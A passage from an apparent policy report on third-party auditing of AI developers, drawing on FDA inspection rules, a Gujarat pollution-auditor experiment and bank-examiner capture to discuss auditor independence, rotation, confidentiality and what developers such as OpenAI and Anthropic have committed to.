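### Making a refusal matter

If a senior manager upholds a refusal, the auditor needs someone else to appeal to. The board can overrule managers who are protecting their own project, but it may be slow or hear only the managers' side. Brundage and colleagues recommend clear routes for escalation and independent mediation, so that disputes don't hold up an audit. Appeals also need short deadlines, because two stages of five working days each would use up a third of a 30-day visit.

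American drug makers have a stronger reason not to obstruct inspectors. Under a 2012 law, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, so a company can lose the right to sell a medicine even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

FDA guidance gives examples of what counts as obstructing an inspection. A company may not postpone an agreed inspection without a good reason, leave the inspector in a conference room without the necessary documents for an unreasonable time, or hand over unreasonably redacted records. But it may require the inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. A developer and an auditor could write a similar list into their agreement, which would help staff tell a reasonable delay from obstruction. They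 could not copy the FDA's penalty, because an AI auditor generally has no power to stop a release. No experiment appears to have measured how much the FDA's rule improved cooperation.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors follow financial auditors in drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer will not show the logs of a monitoring system and gives no good reason, the auditor can assess the risk as if the system did not work. If the reason is good, the auditor should report that it does not know whether the system works, and should still give the developer no credit for it.

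Fixes need tracking, because staff who never see a result may stop reporting problems. After reviewing OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, METR published its own account of what outsiders had recommended and how the company followed up. Tracking fails if the person responsible for a fix also decides when it is finished. In *Comprehension Audits*, a developer can appeal a finding, but if the finding stands, the consequences last until the problem is fixed.

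### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest experimental evidence is about the incentives of auditors, not of the staff they question. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment at 473 factories, about half of which were randomly assigned to a different arrangement.

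For the selected factories, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory's pollution as below the legal limit. The new system reduced such false readings by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories assigned to them under the new one. In response, those factories cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

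*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report for the study's funder, shows clear signs of false readings for airborne particles. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% when independent engineers measured the same kind of factory. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for auditors and 14% for engineers, so some misreporting remained.

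Low fees help explain the old results. Factories that reported a payment paid auditors an average of 24,000 rupees (about $510), but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The new fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 and the least accurate third 35,000.

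Repeating one visit in five was enough to make cheating risky. An auditor who falsified one visit had an 80% chance that it would not be repeated, but for an auditor who falsified ten, the chance that none would be repeated was only 11%.

The researchers also arranged for government inspectors to visit some factories about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the factories' pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. More visits to an AI developer might likewise achieve little if the auditors' findings have no consequences.

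The experiment tested all four changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. AI auditing also differs in that a candid interview is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement. Random assignment needs many qualified auditors whom every developer trusts with its secrets, and few such auditors exist.

Repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests, or interview some of the same people. Paying auditors from a common pool would also help. Brundage and colleagues note that financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with only five possible clients could hardly stay below that, so they call for progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026.

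### Auditors who stay too long

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work alongside a bank's staff for long periods. This helps examiners learn how the bank works and gives employees time to develop trust in them. It can also lead to capture, in which examiners come to see things as the bank's staff do.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with New York Fed staff, found that examiners were too deferential to the banks. One person said that regulatory capture had set in within weeks of their starting the job. These are impressions, but the staff had little reason to criticise their own institution.

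*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared how state and federal examiners rated the same US banks, using certain banks that the law requires them to examine in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. The researchers linked the gap to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study shows that the verdict on an organisation can depend heavily on who examines it, but it doesn't show that close relationships corrupt examiners. If an AI developer had two evaluators take turns, such differences would become visible.

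Bank regulators try to limit capture by rotating examiners, and US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before taking paid work at a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar waiting periods for AI auditors, but warn that long ones could exclude too many of the few available experts.

Rotation also takes up working time in AI because newcomers have so much to learn. Suppose each new member of a six-person team needs three months of training. If everyone stays for three years, two people leave each year, and the team loses six of its 72 working months, or 8%. If everyone stays for one year, it loses 25%. Employees would also have to explain the same systems to strangers every year.

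The size of the audit team matters too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people could not audit a leading AI developer and would struggle just to read everything available to them. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Krell may have an interest in more auditing because his firm works in AI and security, but his point about volume is reasonable. A small team with wide access has to leave most documents unread, and a helpful employee who points to the right one can save it days.

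### What auditors can do to earn cooperation

Developers share more with auditors they trust to keep secrets. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR. When a developer shares an unreleased model with METR, METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on the evaluation can run the model or read its outputs.

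METR's new staff practise answering sensitive questions from a colleague in one-to-one training. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a public prediction market. It logs and reviews each slip and near-miss, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. Developers could use the same approach with their own contact people, who now may learn of a mistake only when security staff call them in.

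METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside auditor examines how an organisation has designed its security controls at one point in time. This gives developers some independent evidence of METR's security, but does not prove that the controls work from day to day. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Disclosing the incidents may have worried some developers, but METR could hardly justify hiding its own failures while asking companies to admit theirs.

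Secrecy can also conflict with openness about an audit. METR's policy warns staff that confirming they lack access to something can reveal information, but a log of refused requests confirms exactly this lack of access. An auditor therefore needs an agreement that specifically allows it to publish refusals, or its own rules may stop it from telling readers what it did not see.

Auditors can also make it easier for staff to cooperate. An engineer can answer a request faster if it specifies the record, the dates and the purpose than if it is for "all relevant logs". Auditors can let staff correct factual errors in a draft, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as long as the company has no undue influence on the conclusions. They can also tell staff what came of their answers, as the NRC advises companies to do.

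### What developers have adopted, and who has checked

Developers have announced several of these practices, but few outsiders have been able to check whether staff follow them.

| Practice | What developers have done, by their own account | What outsiders have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules on sharing | OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information are clear, and it published rules for its assessors in November 2026 | Nothing public; the three dismissed researchers said staff had to guess where the limits were |
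| Sharing by default | Anthropic lets staff share with METR outside three categories | Access announced in October 2026; no public test of how freely staff share |
| Protection for honest mistakes | OpenAI says it forgives them | Nothing public |
| Private interviews | Anthropic allowed METR to hold them in 2025 | METR confirmed the arrangement and used it |
| Paid time for audit work | No published policy found | Nothing public |
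| Preserving records | No published policy for audits found | METR documented a loss of records at OpenAI |
| Log of requests and refusals | OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce publish one | METR published its own log of the Hugging Face investigation |
| Escalation to the board | OpenAI lets Transluce go to a board committee | Nothing yet, as the pilot starts in December 2026 |
| Tracking of fixes | OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, and says it fixed the weaknesses found in its monitoring | METR reported on the gpt-oss follow-up; it did not verify the monitoring fixes |

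The best-confirmed practices are those that auditors could observe during their own work. For example, METR reported in its October 2025 review that Anthropic had supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It is harder for auditors to observe whether an engineer chose not to mention something, or whether a manager would really forgive a mistake.

Developers' own answers can also be hard to interpret. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked the answer that it had commissioned outside tests before releasing its model, but then explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. xAI answered that it had commissioned none. OpenAI named its testers and said that at least one had continuous access for more than two weeks. Its answer is the easiest to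 check, because anyone can ask the testers.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope of the work, the access it had and any other limits. The report could provide the first outside account of whether a developer's staff share information as freely as the company's rules allow.
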